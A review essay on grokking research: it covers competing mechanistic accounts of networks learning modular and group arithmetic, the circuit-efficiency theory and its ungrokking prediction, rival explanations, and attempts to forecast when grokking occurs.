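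Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed even the general method in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and found neurons that detect simple properties of the result, such as whether the first object ends up in fifth place.

If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the first object ends up fifth. A neuron can detect this by adding two inputs, using a different number for each possible halfway place. The first rearrangement contributes the number for the place where it puts the first object, and the second contributes the negative of the number for the place it moves to fifth. The inputs cancel only when the two places match. The rearrangements that send a given object to a given place form a coset. Five objects and five places give 25 such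 cosets, and knowing which of them contain a rearrangement is enough to identify it.

Stander and colleagues argue that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation equally well. For example, the logits follow the representation formula because counting shared cosets gives a similar pattern. They found the rest of the evidence, the stored matrices and the matrix multiplication, only in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

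They then tested their account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as the cancelling account implies. Replacing the neurons' cut-off with an absolute value reduced the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. This fits the coset account, because a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from nonzero values, and the cut-off discards half of the nonzero values.

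Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined both explanations and found that each correctly describes individual neurons but not how the neurons combine. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. Neurons built from such a set use a single representation and are also constant on cosets, which would explain what both earlier teams reported.

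Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions might have refuted the coset explanation, but the original results were only weak evidence for it. Many ablations have the same limitation, because removing a set of weights can't show which of two theories is right if the weights matter under both.

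Wu and colleagues' new account does better on a stricter test, in which they calculated the minimum accuracy that each explanation guarantees. Their account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks tended to learn one four-by-four representation rather than the other: it needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs 100. But Wu and colleagues already knew about this tendency when they explained it, and they claim to understand only about half of their networks.

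So three teams studied nearly identical networks, with full access to every weight and every possible input, and each gave a different explanation. Chughtai and colleagues found their algorithm in all seven groups, but that finding now looks less secure because the measures they used can't reliably distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives.

### Subtraction, multiplication and polynomials

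Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested other operations modulo 97. They hypothesised that each operation would have its own pattern of waves, and devised two measures to detect it. Frequency density is the share of waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest, so it falls when a network uses only a few. The coefficient ratio compares cosines with sines and falls when either dominates.

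Frequency density tracked grokking in addition, where it fell as the network grokked while the coefficient ratio stayed high. In multiplication, only the coefficient ratio fell as the network grokked. Frequency density stayed at its maximum of 1.0 throughout, so it did not detect the change.

Furuta and colleagues expected networks trained on subtraction to form circuits similar to those for addition, because the trigonometry differs only by a sign. The embeddings were similar, but later weights were lopsided in a way that addition's weren't. When the researchers froze the inner layers of a network that had grokked subtraction and trained only the outer ones, it failed to relearn subtraction.

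Networks trained on the polynomials (a + b)² and (a + b)³ grokked and produced a few strong waves. Networks trained on the similar-looking a² + ab + b² didn't grok when given the usual 30 per cent of the table as training data, and they showed no clear pattern.

The multiplication result probably reflects a flaw in the measure rather than in the Fourier account. Multiplication modulo a prime turns into addition if one relabels the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. A network that had discovered this would have waves that are regular when the numbers are ordered by exponent but look irregular in the usual order.

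*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports this for a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The embedding had no key frequencies in the usual order and four after relabelling. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) found a similar change modulo 97, the modulus that Furuta and colleagues used. Relabelling made the main wave up to 5.9 times as prominent for multiplication but made the waves much weaker for addition. The addition control shows that relabelling doesn't produce waves in just any network.

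Of the recurrence results, this one best supports the Fourier account. The account and a little number theory predict it without first looking at a multiplication network, and the prediction could easily have been wrong. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out that every finite group in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter reduces to modular additions done side by side, so the same reasoning should extend to all such groups.

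### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text rather than from a table. Ordinary addition doesn't obviously require numbers to wrap around, so circular representations of numbers would be more surprising here.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that slow waves mainly help a pretrained model estimate the size of a sum, while fast ones help it find remainders, such as whether the sum is odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate. Giving them number embeddings from a pretrained model fixed this. The waves therefore seem to come from pretraining on text, unlike those in Nanda and colleagues' network.

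*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), gives an explanation closer to the one for toy networks. They studied three models with six to eight billion weights and found that each represents numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a steady rise with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, and they support this by substituting fitted helices for parts of the models' internal states. But they don't know exactly how the models turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and that step distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

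Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is in the nineties. Another works like a lookup table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and the two pathways together produce 95.

Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, and combining two partial answers resembles McCracken and colleagues' abstract plan. A lookup table isn't a rotation, but the two descriptions could be compatible. Anthropic's method breaks a computation into separate features that are active for particular inputs, and a smooth rotation divided up this way might look like a table. Nobody has settled this by testing both explanations on the same model, so the problem of rival explanations, which arose for permutations, also arises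 for language models.

### How well the recurrence prediction did

The prediction did well in its loose form. Networks trained on modular arithmetic often represent numbers with a few waves, even in multiplication, where the waves were hidden at first. Researchers also got a good idea from the toy results of what to look for in language models, and they found periodic number representations there that few would have guessed from the training text.

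The strict prediction that other networks would use the same steps as Nanda and colleagues' network did badly. Changing the attention alone produced a different pattern of logits, many runs had no clear circles, and the permutation networks supported three different accounts. More specific expectations also failed, such as Chughtai and colleagues' about simple representations and Furuta and colleagues' about subtraction.

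One narrower prediction has held up. Zhong and colleagues found that the strength of a small transformer's attention indicates whether it will behave more like a Clock or a Pizza. A team arguing against the distinction trained new networks and found the same difference, with some exceptions. But this prediction concerns how a network will add once it has learned to. Networks of both kinds learn the task perfectly, so knowing which kind to expect doesn't help predict whether or when a network will grok.

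## Have explanations of why grokking happens predicted anything new?

At least one explanation has. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, predicted that a network that had grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it was trained further on too few examples. They then ran the experiment and observed this effect, which they call ungrokking.

The Fourier account describes the method a network ends up with. Varma and colleagues asked why a network that already answers every training question correctly would switch methods.

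### Circuit efficiency

In one explanation of grokking, the network can contain two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises. Either can bring training accuracy to 100 per cent, so training accuracy can't explain why the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one.

Their explanation is that the circuits differ in cost. The parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures how large the weights are overall. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces per unit of parameter norm. With weight decay, training minimises a total of two terms:

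$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training examples, and the second is a penalty on the squared norm, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Once the network gets every training answer right, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 always lowers the first term, because the network becomes more confident in correct answers. But larger logits need larger weights, which raise the second term. Training settles where these two effects balance. An efficient circuit produces more confidence for the same penalty, so the network can still lower its total loss by shifting norm from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one.

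On this theory, grokking happens when a network can learn both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. Without this slower development, generalisation would not be delayed.

Varma and colleagues used a small simulation to check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits, and training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. When the generalising table needed half the norm of the memorising one but started out learning more slowly, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed twice the norm, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. However, the researchers set the slower learning by hand, and they list the reason generalising circuits develop more slowly among their unsolved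 puzzles.

### The critical dataset size

If we add one example to the training set, the generalising circuit already answers it correctly and needs no extra weight norm, but the memorising circuit probably gets it wrong and needs more norm to store the answer. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalising stays equally efficient.

With only three or four examples, memorising should be the cheaper option. Somewhere in between, the two cost the same. If P is the norm a circuit needs to produce logits of some fixed size, the critical dataset size is the number of examples at which

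$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 for any number of examples, while the memorising circuit needs 20 for 500 examples, 30 for 1,000 and 45 for 3,000. The critical dataset size is then 1,000. A network trained on 3,000 examples should eventually grok, and one trained on 500 should keep memorising.

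The strength of weight decay, λ, doesn't affect which circuit has the smaller penalty, because doubling λ doubles the penalty on both. Stronger weight decay may make grokking happen sooner, but it shouldn't move the threshold.

Power and colleagues had already found that networks sometimes fail to generalise from small training sets, so some threshold in training set size was not a new prediction. The new ones were about what happens when a network's training set is reduced from above the threshold to below it, or is close to the threshold in size.

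### Ungrokking

A network that has grokked can be trained further on only a small part of its old data. If that part is below the critical size, memorising it takes less parameter norm than generalising. Training should then move norm back to the memorising circuit, even though the network already answers every remaining example correctly, and the network should start getting the other questions wrong.

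Varma and colleagues say that this is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on something new. But their theory makes more specific predictions. Removing training examples should cause the forgetting even if no new ones are added. Final test accuracy should change sharply around a particular dataset size and shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

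They tested this on addition modulo 113, with a one-layer transformer much like Nanda and colleagues'. They first trained the network on all 12,769 questions, then on only a subset. It still answered the omitted questions almost perfectly when the subset was larger, but with smaller subsets its accuracy on them fell to nearly zero, even though it still got every training question right. Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected how this accuracy varied with subset size.

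The change is steep but not instantaneous, since some networks left with 800 to 1,000 examples ended at about 70 per cent accuracy. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutations. In many of them, accuracy collapsed in the same way, often to nearly zero. On most of these tasks, the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

Networks trained from scratch needed roughly 2,000 examples to reach 70 per cent accuracy, while ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with less than half as many. If the critical dataset size depended only on the efficiency of two fixed circuits, these numbers should agree. Varma and colleagues conclude that critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

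### Measuring efficiency, and semi-grokking

Another of their four predictions concerns the theory's premise that memorising needs a larger norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grows, while generalising doesn't. To measure the norm needed for memorising, Varma and colleagues gave the training questions random answers, which leaves nothing to generalise. For generalising, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the Fourier pattern accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. The results matched the prediction, though the norms varied a lot between random starting points, perhaps because different key frequencies are not equally efficient.

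The remaining prediction is much weaker. When the dataset is close to the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, and the theory allows two outcomes. If doubling a circuit's logits less than doubles its squared norm, the total squared norm is smallest when one circuit produces all the output, and the network either groks or doesn't. If it more than doubles the squared norm, the total is smallest when both circuits contribute. The network should then improve late in training but only to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

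Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs, using ten random starting points at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or about 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six runs ended in clear semi-grokking, one of them at 83 per cent accuracy. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One run, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs and then reached 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training, in which case semi-grokking may be a long stage rather than a final state.

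"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" acknowledges that its theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking. The theory would still have been consistent with the results if all 200 runs had either grokked or failed to grok, so the six cases of semi-grokking add little support. Ungrokking was a much stronger test, because a grokked network that kept its accuracy on a tiny dataset would have contradicted the theory.

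### How much did the Fourier circuit contribute?

The argument for ungrokking assumes only that a general method can use weights of the same size as the dataset grows, while a memorising method needs larger ones. It doesn't involve waves or rotations, so someone who had never looked inside a network could have made it. This is also why Varma and colleagues could test it on permutations, where three teams have given three different accounts of the algorithm. Networks should ungrok whether they use the Clock, the Pizza or cosets.

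The Fourier circuit was useful mainly for measurement. Varma and colleagues used it to split the logits of a modular addition network into a part that follows the Fourier pattern and a remainder, which they attributed to memorising. They summed over all 56 frequencies, so they didn't have to know which ones a network would use. They warn that the split tends to overestimate the generalising circuit, because both circuits favour the right answers on training questions and their contributions are hard to separate.

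They also say that tracking these two quantities during training was very useful in forming a working theory, so the detailed account probably helped them think of the coarse one. But the success of ungrokking is evidence for competition between an efficient general method and a less efficient memorising one, and it would be equally strong evidence if the Fourier account were wrong.

The coarse idea has been easy to extend for the same reason. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) applies it to networks of different sizes and reports that larger ones can memorise more randomly labelled examples.

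### Representations and initial weights

Other explanations of grokking have made predictions too, mostly about what will happen if someone changes the training set-up.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) attributes the delay to the difficulty of learning a good representation of the inputs. Varma and colleagues summarise it as studying a simple addition task in which a network generalises perfectly once it has enough data to determine the right structure. This also implies that generalising perfectly requires a minimum amount of data. But a network that has grokked already has the right representation, so the explanation gives no reason to expect it to lose its ability to generalise when examples are removed.

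*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) focuses on the size of the initial weights. A network that starts with very large weights can memorise quickly, but it generalises only after weight decay has reduced the weight norm to an intermediate "Goldilocks zone". This suggests that enlarging the initial weights could produce grokking on ordinary tasks, and Liu and colleagues did produce it this way on tasks other than arithmetic. The prediction was useful because researchers had associated grokking with small arithmetic tables.

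The account also implies that too much weight decay should prevent learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tested this in a model with 12,000 weights that adds modulo 10. The model grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, 90 per cent at a strength of 0.1, and none at 1.0. This agrees with the account, but Pearce and colleagues had seen much the same pattern in 2023, so the result was a replication.

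### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the size of the initial weights matters only because of its effect on how the network learns. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little, relative to their effect on the output, that the network behaves almost like a linear model:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

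Here w₀ stands for the initial weights. The gradient on the right is fixed at the start and acts as a set of features that the network can combine but not change. In "rich" training, the features change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data with its initial features and later learns better ones.

Kumar and colleagues studied a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of inputs with D coordinates. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, but one that learns features needs only about D. With 100 coordinates, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. They therefore predicted that grokking could occur with training sets between these two sizes if the network learned features late, and they found it there.

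Their second prediction was that multiplying the network's output by a large constant, which makes training lazier, would lengthen the delay, and that a small constant would remove it. They observed both effects. They report that adjusting this constant alone makes grokking gradually disappear in the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied. *Position* (2025), which treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, lists other changes that should work for the same reason, including larger target values and smaller inputs.

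These results make the initial weight norm look less fundamental, because changing the scale of the output controls the delay without changing the initial weights.

### Rounding errors

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that networks often fail to grok without weight decay because of rounding errors. A network turns its logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each one by the sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by about 17, the computer therefore rounds the right answer's probability to 1 and the loss to zero. That example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up, and when this happens to enough examples, learning stops.

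Logits get this large because, once the network has memorised every training answer, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up the existing weights. This makes the network more confident without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after this point did line up closely with the direction of the weights, especially in the output layers.

They tested the explanation with two changes to training. The first replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, so that small terms don't vanish from the sum. Networks that had only memorised then grokked without any weight decay. The second removes the part of each update that merely rescales the weights:

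$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla L - \frac{\theta_t\cdot\nabla L}{\theta_t\cdot\theta_t}\,\theta_t\right)$$

If rescaling causes the delay, preventing rescaling should remove the delay. With rescaling prevented, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorising.

Prieto and colleagues can also explain why weight decay helps. It pulls the weights back along the direction that rescaling pushes them. At first, rescaling lowers the ordinary loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty. Later it no longer does, and the remaining updates are the ones that change the network's answers.

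### Grokking without a neural network

All of these explanations concern neural networks, but Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced the same late jump without a neural network. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. They fit the machine exactly to the training data, find which combinations of inputs affect its answers most, give those more weight, and then fit a new machine.

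On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat for about eight rounds, then accuracy rose quickly to 100 per cent. Training loss was zero in every round. There was no gradient descent and no memorising circuit for weight decay to shrink, so the efficiency theory in its original form doesn't apply. Feature learning, which Kumar and colleagues also emphasise, fits this case better.

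The features formed a grid in which each row was a copy of the row above, shifted one place to the right. (For multiplication, this pattern was visible only after the numbers had been relabelled by their exponents.) To test whether this structure alone was enough, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random grids of the same kind. With these inputs, ordinary kernel machines could learn the task, and neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached 100 per cent accuracy within several hundred epochs. Networks given the usual inputs hadn't done so after 3,000.

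In this experiment, unlike in ungrokking, the details of the mechanism were useful. Shifted grids are closely related to Fourier waves, and Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable shifted grids, trained on the whole table, carries out a version of the Fourier algorithm. The general idea of efficiency wouldn't have led anyone to try these grids.

None of these rival explanations naturally predicts ungrokking. They explain why a network is slow to reach a general solution, but not why it would lose one while still answering every training question correctly. The efficiency theory, in turn, gives no reason to change the rounding or the scale of the output. The explanations may be partly complementary, since lazy training and rescaling might each explain the slow learning that Varma and colleagues had to assume.

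### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency theory is that it relies on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Power and colleagues' network did so in a million-step run. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while its weight norm increased, which they present as a counterexample to any theory based on a falling norm.

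Varma and colleagues had called this the biggest limitation of their work. They accept that their explanation is incomplete, but they don't think it is wrong. They speculate that something else also favours generalising circuits, such as a bias in gradient descent itself, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay. Grokking would then be slower with less weight decay but still possible with none.

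In later experiments too, weight decay strongly affected whether and when networks grokked. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning addition and multiplication together grokked after about 13,000 steps at a weight decay of 1.0, after about 98,000 at 0.1, and never at zero. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that none of five networks trained to add modulo 31 without weight decay grokked within 15,000 epochs, while every network that had weight decay and could fit the training set grokked.

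The first of these results counts slightly against the reply. If speed were proportional to the sum of weight decay and some other effect, halving the weight decay should less than double the time. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the time from about 45,000 steps to 98,000, a little more than double. This result shows no sign of a second effect, though each setting had only three random starting points and speed may not be proportional to the sum.

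Prieto and colleagues' work suggests that a weaker effect might be hard to see in an unregularised network because rounding errors could stop the network learning before the effect has had time to act. When they prevented those errors, networks grokked without weight decay, so something else must have favoured the general solution. Their paper and Varma and colleagues' both cite a theoretical result that, in certain networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the size of the weights. That ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. A rising norm is therefore compatible with efficiency as long as the logits rise faster, though it does show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

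This reconciliation is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it by training a grokked network further on only a few hundred examples, without weight decay and with the rounding errors prevented. If efficiency matters without weight decay, the network should still ungrok.

Kumar and colleagues' counterexample is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It uses squared error, which penalises logits that overshoot their targets, so training doesn't keep pushing them higher. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise in such settings without weight decay, so the counterexample may apply only to shallow networks.

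Some theorists now treat weight decay as a secondary factor in grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow rich one, and says weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says the causal relationship between the weight norm and delayed generalisation "remains unclear".

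### Later work on thresholds and lost generalisation

Two later papers bear on ungrokking without repeating the experiment.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report grokking below a critical amount of data. They trained a student network to add modulo 107 and to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The student generalised from 20 per cent of the addition table, even without weight decay. Networks trained without a teacher had not generalised after 30,000 iterations.

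This result doesn't refute the critical dataset size, because the two papers use the term for different things. Singh and colleagues put the threshold at about 25 per cent of the table because networks trained from scratch didn't grok below that. Varma and colleagues saw grokking with 12 to 16 per cent, but only after millions of epochs, so a network that hasn't grokked in 30,000 iterations may just be slow. The teacher's probabilities also give the student information that isn't in the training answers, so even training a student below the true threshold wouldn't be a clean test.

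Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe a loss of generalisation that the efficiency theory did not predict. They trained a small network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. The network grokked, but its test accuracy later fell to about 50 per cent, even though no data had been removed and training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. With a little weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly.

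Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few abnormally large weights, which their theory of trained networks had associated with poor generalisation. They argue that Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory doesn't cover the collapse, because the theory assumes weight decay. If so, anti-grokking is not a failed prediction of that theory.

The same can't be said with confidence about their second example, a transformer adding modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell substantially, from 97 per cent to 68 per cent, but stayed far above the "chance" level mentioned in their abstract, which would be less than 1 per cent. They don't give the weight decay for this network. If they used any, and the training set was above the critical size, the efficiency theory implies that the network should have kept its accuracy.

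## Can the moment of grokking be forecast?

The moment of grokking can be forecast only roughly, and mainly for networks much like those researchers have already trained. Several formulas from 2026 relate the delay before grokking to the training settings, and several measurements change before test accuracy does. But a signal that precedes grokking in every finished run may still be little help in predicting when the next run will grok.

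In 2023, Notsawo and colleagues used oscillations in early learning curves to predict later grokking, as Gning and Dohmatob (2026) recount in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Anyone can see these oscillations in a learning curve without knowing how the network works, but calculating restricted and excluded loss requires that knowledge.

The newer methods don't need the reverse-engineered circuit either. They differ in whether researchers set the constants and tested the method on the same runs, how the method behaves on runs that never grok, and whether it works on other tasks and architectures.

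### A bound on the delay

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved how long grokking must take in ridge regression, fitting a linear model with weight decay. Their model has more weights than training examples, so the examples determine only some combinations of the weights, which training fits quickly. The other combinations start at random values and make predictions on new inputs inaccurate until weight decay slowly shrinks them.

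For random inputs and weak weight decay, the following holds with high probability:

$$t_2 \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\left(\frac{\nu^2}{8\epsilon}\left(1-\frac{n}{m}\right)\right)$$

Here t₂ is the first step at which the test loss falls to the threshold ε. The model has m weights and is trained on n examples, ν² is the variance of the starting weights, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of weight decay.

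The default experiment had 1,000 weights, 100 examples, a starting variance of 1, a step size of 1, weight decay of 0.0001 and a threshold of 0.01. The quantity inside the logarithm is 12.5 × 0.9 = 11.25, so the logarithm is 2.42. Dividing by 0.000202 shows that the test loss can't reach 0.01 before about step 11,980. A companion bound implies that the training loss stays below 0.01 from about step 1,500. Halving the weight decay would double the bound for test loss and leave the one for training loss almost unchanged.

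These constants come from a proof rather than from fitting finished runs. But the formula gives only the earliest possible time. Directly calculating how fast the leftover weights decay puts the crossing near step 23,000, almost twice as late as that minimum.

Generalising is also easier here than in modular arithmetic. In the default experiment, a model that always answered zero would have a test loss of about 0.001, well under the threshold, so the model only has to lose its random starting weights rather than discover a rule. Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer nonlinear network to output zero for every input. Its delay responded to the settings in similar ways, but the match was only qualitative.

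### When weight decay makes the delay longer

In Gning and Dohmatob's toy model, each input has one weak feature that always reveals the right answer and hundreds of noise features. The model quickly fits most training answers using the noise. It learns the useful feature slowly, because the feature's influence is the product of two weights and grows in proportion to its current size. Without weight decay, making the feature ten times weaker makes the delay about ten times longer.

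In this model, adding weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much prevents generalisation. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal strength of 0.01, the theory implies the model can reach 95 per cent test accuracy only if weight decay is below about 0.00017. On simulated data, the model without weight decay reached 95 per cent at about the predicted time, and the model with weight decay of 0.001 never reached that accuracy. The theory therefore predicted both results without fitted constants, although the researchers knew the signal strength only because they had chosen it.

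In ridge regression, by contrast, more weight decay shortens the delay, and with none the bound on the delay is infinite. Both results can be right because the slow process in ridge regression is the removal of leftover weights, while in the other model it is the growth of a useful feature. A forecaster can't tell which formula to use for a new network from the training settings alone, and would also need to know something about what the network is slowly learning or losing.

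### The norm-separation law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply the idea of shrinking weights to small transformers. They assume that a memorising network has a larger parameter norm than one that generalises, and that the squared norm shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. To calculate the delay, they divide the squared norm at memorisation by the squared norm after grokking, take the natural logarithm, and divide the result by that fraction.

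For addition modulo 97, the average squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307. At the reported shrinkage rate of 0.00145 per step, the law predicts a delay of about 1,820 steps, but the actual delay was 950. The paper's table gives a prediction of 1,322 steps, which matches a rate of about 0.002 instead.

The 293 runs include many that never grokked. With weight decay between 0.1 and 1, all forty networks in one experiment grokked. With weight decay of 2, only three of ten did, and with 5, none did. None of the networks with weight decay of 0.01 or less grokked within 15,000 steps, but this is a weak test, because at 0.01 the law would probably give a delay of more than 100,000 steps. On a task like Barak and colleagues' hidden-bits problem, none of 15 runs showed a delay. The norm in those runs was larger at the end than at memorisation, so the law correctly implies that they shouldn't grok.

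To turn the law into a forecast, Truong and colleagues measured the norm when training accuracy reached 99 per cent, tracked it as it shrank for up to another 100 steps, and extrapolated to its final value. They tried this on 60 runs with identical settings. The predicted delay was wrong by 34.6 per cent on average and too long in 57 of the runs.

The law's average error of 31 per cent is worse than it sounds, because the runs were very alike. For the ten runs the paper lists individually, guessing that each would take as long as the average of the other nine gives an average error of about 13 per cent. A formula that does worse than the average of past runs is useful only if it works in new settings, where there are no past runs to average.

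The law can be tested against the same team's other paper, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026). Truong, Truong and colleagues trained almost the same network, with the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay, but on 20 per cent of the table instead of 50. The network memorised its examples within about 500 steps and grokked at step 14,360 on average. For the law to predict this delay, the squared norm would have to shrink by a factor of about a million, even at the slowest rate the law allows. In the first paper's tests with different moduli, the factor was between 7.5 and 28.5.

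The weight norm in the second paper didn't fit the law either, since it rose and then levelled off, and the law requires it to fall for grokking to occur. Power and colleagues had already found that the amount of training data strongly affects the delay, so a law that can't account for that effect isn't much use for forecasting a new run.

### How large a model must be

Model size also affects whether a network groks at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, using half of each table. They found that a network can be large enough to memorise its training answers and still not grok. They estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising the training answers for modulus 113 would take about 55,000 weights, but networks well above this size still generalised without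 a delay.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. For each size, they measured how many epochs a network needed to memorise random answers and how many it needed to generalise on the real task. Small networks generalise before they could memorise. Larger networks memorise much faster, and grokking begins near the size at which the two times are equal. For modulus 113, their fitted formulas put this size at about 240,000 weights.

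A size counted as grokking only if all ten runs had a delay. Across ten primes, the smallest such size almost always rose with the measured crossing point (a rank correlation of 0.988), but the crossing point was typically about 48 per cent higher than that size. The crossing point isn't a forecast on its own, because finding it involves training the networks until they generalise.

Song and Ye could still use the formulas to forecast, by fitting them to primes from 97 to 139 and extending them to larger primes. Very large networks should again generalise before they memorise, because their memorisation time levels off at a few epochs while their generalisation time keeps falling. Grokking should therefore occur only within a range of network sizes. The formulas implied that this range would narrow as the prime increased and disappear above about 168 (uncertainty interval 149 to 193).

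The range did narrow. Above 168, consistent grokking occurred in five cases, at 173, 181 and 191, and in none of the sizes tried at 193, 197 or 199. The predicted limit was wrong, but the predicted trend held on data that had not been used to set the constants. Of these results, this is the closest to a prediction of a new phenomenon, although it forecasts which networks will grok rather than when they will.

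The approach only partly carries over to other settings. The crossing point still tracked the start of grokking when Song and Ye changed the weight decay, the learning rate, the share of training data or the arithmetic operation. But the size of the error changed, so each new setting needs its own calibration. Their tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

### Curvature as a warning signal

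The other approach is to watch for signs of grokking during training. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026, not the Xu of the ridge regression paper) tests whether the order of two training updates matters. One copy of the network trains on batch A and then batch B, and another trains on B and then A. If the gradients didn't change as the weights moved, both copies would end up with the same weights. On a curved loss surface, their weights usually differ. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two copies' weights, divided by the product of the two updates' sizes.

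Xu takes five of these measurements every 100 to 500 steps. The alarm goes off when their median exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking.

The newer paper applies the same rule, with the same constants, to two different tasks and two other transformer designs. One task is to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the other is to track how deeply brackets are nested. In the command task, 12 of 13 networks grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth. In the bracket task, 15 of 16 networks grokked, and the alarm went off first in all 15, according to the table of results. So the signal carries over to new tasks, at least among small transformers.

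The warning doesn't indicate when grokking will happen. In two runs on the command task with the same learning rate, it came at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Across both tasks, the warning came 200 to 112,000 steps before grokking.

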